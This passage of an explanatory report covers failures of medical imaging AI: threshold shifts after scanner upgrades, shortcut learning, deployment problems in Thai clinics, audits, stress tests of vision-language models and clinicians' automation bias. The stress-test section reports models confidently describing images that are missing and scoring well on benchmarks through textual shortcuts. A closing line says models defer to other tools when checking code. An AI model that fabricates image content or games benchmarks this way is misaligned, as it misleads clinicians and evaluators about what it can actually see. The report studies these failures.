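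Mia had European safety certification, and its developer, Kheiron Medical Technologies, supplied a threshold of 0.1117. The company had calibrated Mia on several makes of X-ray unit, including an older Hologic model, but had not evaluated it on the newer Hologic model that Aberdeen used.

Mia's AUC in Aberdeen was 0.95, so it ranked the mammograms well. But at the preset threshold it would have called back 48.3% of the women for more tests, when the screening service had actually called back about 5%. Most of the women Mia called back would have been healthy, so no clinic could have used it at that threshold.

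The researchers then gave the company 16,204 exams from the same service to choose a threshold for Aberdeen, and left those exams out of the later testing. The company first chose 0.2938. When the researchers plotted the monthly recall rate at this threshold, they saw it jump on a different date for each of four X-ray units. The AI had not changed, but information stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that unit's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

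| | AI's monthly recall rate | First human reader's monthly recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 8.3% to 13.2% | 3.8% to 6.9% |
| After the upgrade | 23.8% to 38.6% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The human readers were as accurate after the upgrade as before it. The new version included several enhancements that may have changed how the images looked, but the researchers did not establish which one was responsible. Coincidence is a poor explanation, because four units each showed a jump when they were upgraded, and the upgrades happened on different dates.

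The company then set two thresholds, 0.2712 for images from before the upgrade and 0.4319 for images from after it. The results on the 45,444 exams kept for testing were as follows.

| | Preset threshold | Two local thresholds | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Cancers flagged, of 303 | 298 | 277 | 261 |
| Other women flagged | 21,631 | 5,619 | 2,185 |

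With the new thresholds, Mia missed 21 cancers it had previously flagged but avoided about 16,000 false alarms. It still recalled too many women to replace a human reader under British standards, which accept a recall rate below 9%, and the researchers thought it would work best combined with human readers. It would be useful in that role because it flagged 47 of the 138 women who later had interval cancers.

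An upgrade that had no visible effect on the human readers roughly tripled the AI's alarms. An effect that large is hard to dismiss, although this was one product at one centre, the images are now seven to ten years old, and newer software may cope better.

### What a new threshold can repair

Suppose that on Aberdeen's machines every woman's score had simply risen by 0.2. The AUC would not have changed, and adding 0.2 to the threshold would have put everything right. The real shift was surely less tidy, but it was close enough to this for new thresholds to remove most of the false alarms. (In the hip-fracture study the scores moved the other way, and the model missed fractures instead.)

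Aberdeen needed two thresholds because the upgrade changed the scores of mammograms from the upgraded units. With a single threshold of 0.2712, the AI would have called back far too many women from those units, and with 0.4319 it would have missed more cancers among women screened on the older software.

A threshold only decides where to cut the ranking, so it is of little use when the ranking itself is wrong. For the pneumonia network, Zech and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each test set, low enough to catch at least 95% of the pneumonia there. On the mixture of its two training hospitals, the network still cleared 70.6% of the X-rays without pneumonia. In Indiana, even with a threshold chosen for Indiana, it cleared only 23.0%. The hip model from the matching experiment is a more extreme case. Its AUC was 0.52, so any threshold would flag nearly as large a share of the healthy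 hips as of the broken ones.

A hospital that gets strange results from its software should therefore check the AUC on its own patients first. If the AUC is still high, a new threshold will probably help. If it has fallen sharply, the hospital needs a different model.

This check is hard because it requires local cases with known outcomes. In Aberdeen, screening found cancer in about 8 of every 1,000 women, so collecting 200 cancers means screening about 25,000 women. The researchers had so few cancers from after the upgrade that they had to give the company 35 extra ones to stabilise the second threshold. A clinic could instead pick whatever threshold produces a normal recall rate. It can do this without knowing who has cancer, but it would not know how many cancers it was missing. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues expect that many centres would lack the data or expertise to recalibrate,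 and suggest national datasets for the purpose. Any later upgrade of the X-ray units could make the new threshold wrong again.

### Different patients

Software can read scans as well as before and still become less useful where a disease is rarer, because a larger share of its alarms will be false. Zech and colleagues also trained a network on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone. Of the X-rays it flagged, 48.2% showed pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 1.4% did at the NIH, although it caught the same share of pneumonia cases at both.

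Nearly all of the drop occurred because few patients at the NIH had pneumonia. Lower specificity, which fell from 43.2% to 17.5%, contributed a little, but even if it had stayed at 43.2%, only about 2% of the alarms at the NIH would have been correct.

If only the disease rate has changed, a hospital can correct for it with arithmetic. This works when the scores are well-calibrated probabilities, meaning, for example, that half the patients who score 50% have the disease. The new hospital converts each score to odds and multiplies by the ratio of its own disease odds to the old hospital's. Mount Sinai's rate of 34.2% is odds of 0.52, and the NIH's 1.2% is odds of 0.012, about 43 times lower. A score of 50% at Mount Sinai therefore becomes odds of 1 to 43 at the NIH, or about 2.3%.

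The correction assumes that diseased patients look the same at both hospitals and that healthy patients do too, which is rarely exactly true. *Toward universal representations of the living* (Vallée, 2026) therefore says that such adjustments can only "partially mitigate" a change in the mix of patients, though they need no new labelled cases.

A system can fail at another hospital when the patients' anatomy makes their scans harder for the software to read. Suleman and colleagues review a study in which Harper and colleagues tested a neck-fracture detector on CT scans of injured older people. Sensitivity was 86%, close to the original 85%, but specificity fell from 94% to 70%. The review suggests that age-related changes in anatomy or poorer scans may be to blame. It reports that only 50 patients in the study had no fracture, so the true specificity could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%.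 Even at 82%, the false-alarm rate would be three times the original.

Some apparent failures reflect different definitions of disease. Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the labels at the NIH and in Indiana were stricter. A model that had learned one definition would score lower under the other even if it read every X-ray the same way. Vallée lists differences in labelling as a separate reason for failure, alongside shortcuts and changes in the mix of patients, and notes that one system can have all three problems at once.

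### Clinics that don't resemble the laboratory

Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, had problems in Thailand that changing its threshold for disease would not have fixed. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the results could take ten weeks. The software was meant to give a result in under ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%.

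Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. The developers had trained the software on high-quality photographs and, as a precaution, built it to reject any below a set standard. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. MIT Technology Review reports that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images.

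At first, every patient with a rejected image was referred to a specialist, which meant going to another clinic on another day. Some patients had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they could see no sign of disease in the rejected image, and some wasted time retaking or editing images. The software also ran on remote servers, so a slow internet connection held up the whole queue. One nurse said her clinic had seen only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

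None of this would appear in a table of sensitivity and specificity for the photographs the software accepted. A cautious system should refuse to judge a blurred image, so the rejections were not a malfunction. The trouble arose because the designers had attached a burdensome consequence to each refusal and had not expected so many.

To fix this, the team stopped referring these patients automatically, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Instead, eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records and decided whether the patient needed to travel.

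Beede's team did its fieldwork alongside a study of the software's accuracy. That study appears to be the one reported in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), which covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The software caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases. Regional retina specialists who checked the same photographs caught 84.8%, with practically the same specificity. The clinics referred 31.5% of all the patients, a figure that includes people with unreadable photographs or poor eyesight as well as those with eye disease.

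The software was outperforming specialists in a programme where nurses were struggling to use it. Both could happen because the trial measured how well the software read photographs, while the nurses had to get a whole queue of people through in a morning.

The programme has since grown, though Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* says that bringing the software into clinics "was not easy". By October 2024 it had supported more than 600,000 screenings, according to Ophthalmology Breaking News' *Google Licenses Diabetic Retinopathy AI for Free Screenings in India and Thailand* (2024). That month Google announced that it was working with three partners that aimed to provide six million more in India and Thailand over ten years. Thailand's share is about one million, free to patients, according to Wang (2025), in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic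 retinopathy*. About six million Thais have diabetes, so this is enough to screen about one in 60 of them each year.

### How common are these losses?

Most imaging systems do somewhat worse at a new hospital, and a minority do much worse. In the largest count, a review of 86 algorithms that Suleman and colleagues cite, 81% lost accuracy on outside data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 of AUC. Vallée gives 0.05 to 0.15 as the common range of loss, apparently from the same review. That range seems slightly pessimistic, since about three-quarters of the algorithms lost less than 0.10 or nothing.

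Suleman and colleagues' own review covers newer work, from 2022 to mid-2025, and reports a smaller median loss of about 0.03. This number deserves little weight because only six studies met the review's criteria, on conditions as different as COVID-19 and multiple sclerosis, and only four of those gave an AUC for both settings. The review's other main figure, a loss of up to 24 percentage points of specificity, comes entirely from the study of broken necks.

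The studies the reviewers excluded may be more informative. They screened 318 titles and abstracts and rejected 211 because the researchers had not tested their system on outside data. So the size of the drop in performance on outside data may be unknown for most published systems.

The six studies contain some hints about how to reduce the drop in performance. Systems trained on data from several hospitals tended to have smaller drops. In one study of brain scans, adding artificially generated examples to the training data raised the AUC at outside hospitals from 0.836 to 0.933. Training on several hospitals is sensible, but it helps only if the system can't use the hospital an image came from to predict the diagnosis. The pneumonia network learned its shortcut because its developers had pooled data from two hospitals with very different rates of disease.

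Reviews that count drops in AUC also miss failures like the one in Aberdeen, where the AUC was high but the threshold was wrong. Serious problems at new hospitals are therefore probably more common than these reviews suggest, at least where nobody adjusts the threshold first.

Commercial products have this problem too. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* (Kumar, Dougherty and colleagues, 2025) describes Aidoc's FDA-cleared detector of broken necks, which had a sensitivity of about 89.8% in one large study and 54.9% in a later evaluation in real use. The paper doesn't explain the gap, and we can't tell from the two sensitivities alone whether a lower threshold would have caught the missed fractures.

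## What can testing before use find?

A hospital that buys imaging software wants to learn about such failures before they harm a patient. The software's average score is little help, because it can be excellent even if the software does terribly on one kind of case.

### How an average hides a failure

Suppose software reads 10,000 scans, 100 of which show a rare form of the disease, and gets 99% of the 10,000 right. It could still get half of the 100 rare cases wrong if it made only 50 errors on the other 9,900 scans. Fixing every error on the rare form would raise its accuracy only to 99.5%, and a buyer comparing two products might not notice the difference. A smaller test would reveal even less, because a set of 400 scans would contain about four of the rare form, and the software would get about two of them wrong.

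*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named this problem. Hidden stratification means that the cases under one label fall into distinct unlabelled groups, and the software may do much worse on one of them. "Lung cancer", for example, covers tumours that look quite different. Serious forms of a disease tend to be rarer than mild ones, so the group with the worse results may contain the patients whom errors would harm most.

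Their main example supports the warning by Zech and colleagues about chest tubes. A radiologist reviewed a chest X-ray network's errors on collapsed lungs and noticed that many of the missed cases had no tube. The radiologist then checked every case of collapsed lung in the test set and found a tube in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a tube and 0.77 for those without. The network did worse on the patients without a tube, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

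Software can help find such groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a program to group the collapsed lungs by how the network represented them internally, then compared error rates. In the group with many errors, 17% of patients had a tube, compared with 84% in the group with few. But the same method failed to separate the known subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one reason. Training pushes a network to ignore variation irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as small differences in how a technician took the image, so the network may have discarded the feature that distinguishes the group with many errors. Breaking the results down by age, sex or scanner finds only the groups that somebody recorded, so a person still has to look at the errors to find the rest.

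### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues turned this kind of search into a procedure that a developer or a hospital can follow.

The auditor first writes down what the software is for, including which patients it covers, who will use it and what happens after each result, because these determine which errors matter. The hip-fracture model, for instance, was meant to get patients admitted and operated on sooner and to spare others an unnecessary scan.

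Next, the auditor lists the ways the software, or the people and machines around it, could fail. Engineers call this a failure modes and effects analysis. Each possible failure gets a score for how much harm it would do, how often it would happen and how easily staff would catch it. In the hip-fracture audit, scores for harm ran from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and scores for frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The auditor dropped the score for ease of catching because staff would have struggled to catch most of the failures. The combined score only ranks the risks, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating any value as safe.

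The auditor then gathers the test data, earlier evaluations and descriptions of how the developers built the model. Companies rarely share the training data or the code, but these matter less than one might expect. A network can make almost no errors on its training data and still do poorly in a clinic, and an auditor can learn most of what the code would reveal by submitting new cases and looking at the outputs.

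The auditor first tests the software on groups of cases chosen in advance. Some groupings are standard, such as age and sex, and others are specific to the task, such as X-rays with and without a chest tube. An expert also reviews every error, looking for features that several errors share and for mistakes that no specialist would make. When a feature looks suspicious, the expert finds all the cases that have it, including those the software got right, as the hip-fracture auditor did with abnormal bone. Finally, the auditor can alter the images to see which changes make the software fail. Liu and colleagues describe researchers who misled a COVID-19 detector with the left-right marker on the X-ray and the position of the patient's shoulders.

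In response to the audit, the developer may retrain the model or change its threshold. The hospital can add a human check, or stop using the software for some patients or altogether. It can also agree beforehand to switch the software off at once if its performance falls below a set level.

Liu and colleagues describe all this as a search for the worst mistake a system could make, in keeping with the medical maxim "first, do no harm". An accuracy score counts a missed hairline crack and a missed displaced fracture as one error each, though the consequences may be very different. A hospital also can't tell from the score where to be careful. If it knows that the software usually fails on patients with Paget's disease, it can send their X-rays straight to a radiologist and keep using the software for everyone else.

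### A handful of cases and one expert's eye

One objection to audits is that they rest on very little evidence. The hip-fracture audit was done by one radiologist, Oakden-Rayner, and its main finding came from six hips. Another radiologist might have grouped the ten errors differently, and anyone who checks enough features will eventually find one that several errors share.

Liu and colleagues reply, as the hip-fracture study does, that an audit raises suspicions for a larger sample to test. This answers the worry about false alarms well, since a false alarm leads only to a follow-up study. At the test set's rate of six in 400, collecting 100 abnormal hips would take about 6,700 X-rays, though searching old reports for "Paget's disease" would be much quicker.

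Auditing a sample of scans does little to address dangers that the auditor never sees. If a type of case turns up once in 1,000 scans, there is a 67% chance that a random set of 400 contains none. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues were particularly concerned about rare groups with high error rates. So although an audit is valuable when it finds a problem, a clean result is only weak evidence that rare cases are safe.

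### Trying the software on local patients

Even a thorough audit by the developer can't show how well the software will work at another hospital. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (2024), a joint statement from five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues say that each site would ideally test a product on its own data before using it, but they acknowledge that this may not be feasible. At a minimum, they want the hospital to compare its scanners and patients with those in the developer's tests and, if these differ, to proceed with great caution, if at all.

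The cheapest test is to run the software on stored scans. The hospital already knows what happened to many of those patients, so it can measure sensitivity and choose a threshold. In Aberdeen, such a test showed that the preset threshold would have led to nearly half the women being called back. But the hospital may have upgraded its machines since the scans were taken, and whoever selected the scans may have left out the blurred ones. The test also doesn't show whether the hospital's computers will deliver the right images to the software on a busy morning.

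Silent running, also called shadow mode, covers some of these gaps. The software processes each new scan as it arrives, and the hospital records the outputs without showing them to the treating clinicians. This shows how many scans the software would flag among current patients, how many it can't read and whether its connections to the hospital's systems work. The Derby evaluation of mammography software ran this way, so the radiologists there could judge the product unsafe before it influenced anyone's care.

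Silent running is worse than stored scans for measuring sensitivity, because a missed cancer may not become apparent for months or years. It also can't show what clinicians will do with the outputs, because clinicians never see them. There is also no agreed way to do it. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a worldwide review found huge variation in how researchers conduct silent trials and what they measure.

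### Seven hospital trusts in Manchester

A recent deployment combined the two methods. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester prepared to use Annalise, a commercial product that can detect 124 findings on a chest X-ray. The trusts wanted Annalise to move possible lung cancers up the reading list, so they had to decide which findings should give an X-ray priority.

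In June and July 2024 the software ran silently on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested, which showed how often each finding occurred in routine work. Two months was too short to learn which of these patients had cancer, so the researchers also ran the software on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer. They then compared three sets of findings.

| Findings that trigger a flag | Known cancers flagged | Routine X-rays flagged |
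|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The trusts' specialists chose the 32 findings in the middle row. If 1% of the routine patients had a detectable cancer, as the researchers assumed, going from 18 findings to 32 would flag about 1,500 more X-rays and catch about seven more cancers. Going from 32 to 41 would flag about 2,200 more X-rays and catch about two more cancers.

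The share of routine X-rays flagged is reliable because the researchers counted it directly. Hospitals also need this number most for planning, since a priority list is of little use if two in five X-rays on it are urgent. The 95.9% sensitivity is less certain. The researchers included a cancer only if the original radiologist had reported something abnormal, so the figure does not measure how well the software detects cancers that radiologists overlook. The specialists also chose the findings using the same X-rays that produced the score, and the team included staff from the software's maker. The paper's most impressive figure, that 99.95% of unflagged patients would be free of cancer, depends on the assumption that 1% of patients have cancer. At that rate, 99% of unflagged patients would be free of cancer even if the software flagged nobody.

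### Taking away the picture

General-purpose models that accept both images and text are harder to test because people can ask them almost anything. Developers usually report these models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. In a stress test, researchers change the questions in ways that should have a predictable effect on the answers, then check for that effect.

The simplest change is to remove the image. *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research study (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), did this with questions from two medical journals. OpenAI's GPT-5, then a leading model, scored as follows.

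| Questions | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| 175 from NEJM that clinicians judged to need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |

A patient's history often reveals the diagnosis, so the first row doesn't necessarily show a fault in the model. The last row is odder, because random guessing would score 20%. The researchers suspect that models had picked up patterns in such questions or had seen some of them in training. An older model, GPT-4o, scored only 3.4% without the image because it usually declined to answer, as a doctor would want.

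Gu and colleagues also took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They read this as a sign of brittleness, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. The result also shows that GPT-5 was using the images, because a model that ignored them would have kept giving its old answers and scored at most about 17%.

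*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. The models often described the missing images in confident detail. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on unseen questions from the same benchmark. Beating radiologists on that benchmark is therefore no evidence that a model can read X-rays.

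*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation. If the text alone usually predicts the answer, a model that ignores the image does almost as well in training as one that uses it. The training data also contain no questions with a missing image, so the model isn't trained to point out that an image is missing. The wording of the question is a shortcut, much like the chest tube.

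Asadi and colleagues tried to repair three benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions remained, and GPT-5.1's score on a benchmark of microscope images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Guessing among five options would be expected to score 20%, so an inability to see can't alone explain the low score. The deletion probably left questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. The researchers say the new scores are useful only for comparing the models they tested.

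### Rewording the question

A reliable model should also give the same answer when a doctor rewords a question. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested this with 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and about 93,000 rewordings. Between 3% and 37% of the answers flipped between yes and no, depending on the model and the set of X-rays.

Consistent answers to reworded questions can be misleading, though. In one comparison, the larger of two versions of Google's MedGemma changed its answer on 9.4% of questions, and the smaller on 18.2%. But the larger one also gave the same answer 85% of the time when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, against 66% for the smaller. Ignoring the X-ray removes one thing that could change a model's answer, so a rewording test needs to be paired with a test without the image.

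A model's stated confidence may not reveal the problem either. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models with a blank image or an unrelated photograph in place of a mammogram, and the models' confidence did not fall. These models were already poor at reading mammograms. When asked for the standard category that summarises a mammogram's findings, none did better than if it had always named the most common category.

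The evidence on the newest large models is mixed. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven systems, including Claude Fable 5, on 32 real cases, nearly all with images. The best system passed eight. Six of the cases appeared both as multiple choice and as an open question, giving 42 pairs of verdicts across the seven systems. In 16 pairs, the verdict differed between the two formats, though some verdicts might also have differed if the researchers had asked the same question twice. The researchers picked cases to defeat the models, so the pass rate is weak evidence of how the systems would perform on ordinary patients. One of the researchers works for a company that invites AI developers to test against the unpublished cases.

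*Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (Xia, 2026) found much steadier behaviour. Xia rewrote 400 patient records in six styles, such as anxious, very polite or full of dialect, while keeping the medical facts the same. For each of five leading models, accuracy varied by less than three percentage points between styles, and GPT-6.2 Astra stayed between 97.9% and 99.1%. Because a steady average can hide changes in individual cases, Xia also compared Gemini 4 Carbon's answers case by case. The wording of the main diagnosis changed in 22 of the 400 cases, but only in detail. The records contained no images, so the study doesn't show whether these models are equally steady when they read a scan.

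## When do clinicians accept AI output that is wrong, and do they lose the skill to catch it?

Testing before use will miss some of a system's faults, so hospitals count on clinicians to catch the rest. Clinicians often don't, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. This bias leads to errors of commission, where a clinician acts on a wrong suggestion, such as a mark on healthy tissue, and errors of omission, where a clinician overlooks something because the software did not flag it.

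### Following a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

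| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, still got more than half of the second group wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The inexperienced radiologists were also the easiest to push towards too high a category.

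These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not measure how well the radiologists did without AI. Correct suggestions presumably helped, so the inexperienced group would probably have scored below 79.7% without AI. If they would have scored 50%, for example, correct suggestions raised their score by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about the same amount.

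Radiologists had difficulty telling which AI suggestions to reject, but following the AI was not a foolish strategy. Its suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. If the rates in the table apply to those 40, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% correctly and the very experienced about 71%. An inexperienced radiologist would then have done better by copying every suggestion.

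In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Some of the false alarms were harmless variations in the shape of an artery, which an expert may recognise on sight. That could explain why experience protected readers more here than in the mammogram experiment, though 30 readings per group is a small number.

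People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy suffered about equally in both cases. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that radiologists were more sceptical of the AI than of a human. When the first reader was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if the first reader was an AI. But final accuracy was lower with the AI reading first (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

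### Missing what the software missed

Errors of omission are harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts the reader to look again. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from the British public breast screening programme to judge 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers' median sensitivity on those cancers fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

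This study is stronger evidence than the Dratsch experiment in some ways, because it used real software, had the same people read the same images both times, and established who had cancer through biopsies or three years of follow-up. But it had only ten readers, and the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set, a share the researchers chose so that they would have enough errors to study.

The readers also became better at clearing healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, with specificity on those cases rising from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked when reading alone. Only two did so with the AI, even though it had marked the images in three places. The marks' low suspicion scores of 10% and 35% may have reassured the readers. So part of the drop in sensitivity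 may come from a general reluctance to call women back after seeing the AI's output, and not only from trusting the AI when it leaves a particular spot unmarked.

Eye-tracking cameras showed that, on the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane uses the eye-tracking results to explain the loss of sensitivity, but a 6% fall in fixations seems too small to account for a 32-point drop. Readers may often have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless.

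Radiologists' attention moves towards the AI's marks, which is usually useful. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, a 2025 study led by Jessie Gommers found that radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI flagged, spent less on the rest of the breast, and were more accurate. The same habit would hurt their accuracy when the cancer is somewhere the AI didn't flag.

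An AI can cause errors of omission and still help overall. In the earlier example of 10,000 women with 60 cancers, suppose the AI fails to flag six of the cancers. If radiologists' sensitivity on those six falls from 71% to 39%, they find about two fewer. The AI makes up for this if it helps them find two more among the other 54. The Swedish MASAI trial counted all cancers together, so its higher detection rate already reflects any such losses.

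AI errors may hurt the best readers most. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study of older mammogram software that raised the sensitivity of the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six best by 14.5 points. This makes sense, because weak readers would have missed many of the cancers the software didn't flag anyway.

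### Why rare errors are hard to notice

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Screening already has this problem because few women have cancer, and the AI's mistakes are rarer still. In the example of 10,000 women, the reader missed six cancers among 9,449 clear results, or about one in 1,575. If the AI did as well, a radiologist who double-checked 100 of its clear results a day would come across a missed cancer roughly every three weeks.

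The radiologist would also rarely find out about an AI mistake they had overlooked, because another doctor may diagnose the missed cancer a year or two later. Meanwhile, the AI appears to be right day after day. It is reasonable to trust the AI more as a result, but that trust makes its next mistake harder to catch.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites research showing that computer aids reduce the low-prevalence effect when they are accurate, but lead people to miss more cancers when they are not. In the paper's own experiments, giving people invented but plausible error rates for their performance also reduced the effect. A hospital could tell its radiologists their real error rates instead, since it could hardly give them false ones.

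Mistakes of an unexpected kind are especially easy to overlook. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists didn't notice it. An AI that marked every abnormality might help, but a radiologist busy checking its marks could also miss something that neither was looking for.

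Sánchez points out that the AI in the Dratsch experiment was wrong far more often than real products are, so total harm in a clinic should be lower. But radiologists who rarely see the software fail have less reason to be suspicious, so they could also be less likely to catch any given mistake.

### What counts as over-reliance

Estimates of over-reliance vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* defined automation bias as a radiology trainee giving an answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Such matches are easy to count, but they include trainees who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

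A stricter measure counts only the cases in which someone was right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used it in *Stuck on Suggestions*, where 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images. They worked first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but about 7% of the time they changed a correct assessment to a wrong one. The researchers note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

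Half of the images had a time limit. Under time pressure, the experts did not abandon correct answers more often, but when they did abandon one, they moved further towards the AI's estimate and so made larger errors. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

The researchers also looked at how much the AI's estimate pulled on the final answer in general. A common measure is the weight of advice:

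weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI, and 1 means copying it. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first one. They call this anchoring, but it isn't obviously a bias, because they also explain that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is independent and well intentioned. People usually give advice less weight than that. Averaging becomes a problem when the AI is badly wrong and the expert still gives its estimate equal weight.

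The measured rate of over-reliance also depends on who decides when the AI was wrong. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) tested this in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* with 51 Hungarian high-school students, so their results don't show how radiologists behave. The students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, once alone and once with an AI that was right about 70% of the time. A decision counted as over-reliance if the student ended up agreeing with the AI when it was wrong. This happened in 15.6% of decisions, according to the labels in the public collection that supplied the X-rays.

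One radiologist and two trainee radiologists then regraded the X-rays and considered 23 of the 50 too uncertain to label. Leaving those out lowered over-reliance to 11.4%. Using the new panel's labels for the other 27 lowered it further, to 7.8%.

The second reduction came from just five X-rays, which were originally labelled healthy but which the panel judged arthritic. On three, the AI had answered "arthritis", so 101 decisions to agree with it no longer counted as over-reliance. On the other two, it had answered "healthy", so 51 decisions previously counted as correct now counted as over-reliance. The measured rate had halved without any student changing an answer. The panel's labels are not necessarily better, since its members often disagreed about the exact grade, and Baltay and colleagues do not claim they are.

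A larger problem with the measure is that it counts mistakes the students made before they saw the AI's diagnosis. They had to give their own diagnosis first, and by the original labels they went from right to wrong in only 59 of about 2,550 decisions. The measure counted 15.6% of decisions, or about 398, as over-reliance, so in at least 85% of those the student had already made the same mistake as the AI. To show that an AI misled someone, researchers need to know what that person would have decided without it, and they need a reliable verdict on the case, both of which the Taib study has.

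### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is for clinicians to make their own judgment before they see the AI's. Pesapane tells trainees to do this and calls it "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research in which judging first reduced people's over-reliance. The paper also found that AI models defer to other tools when they check code.

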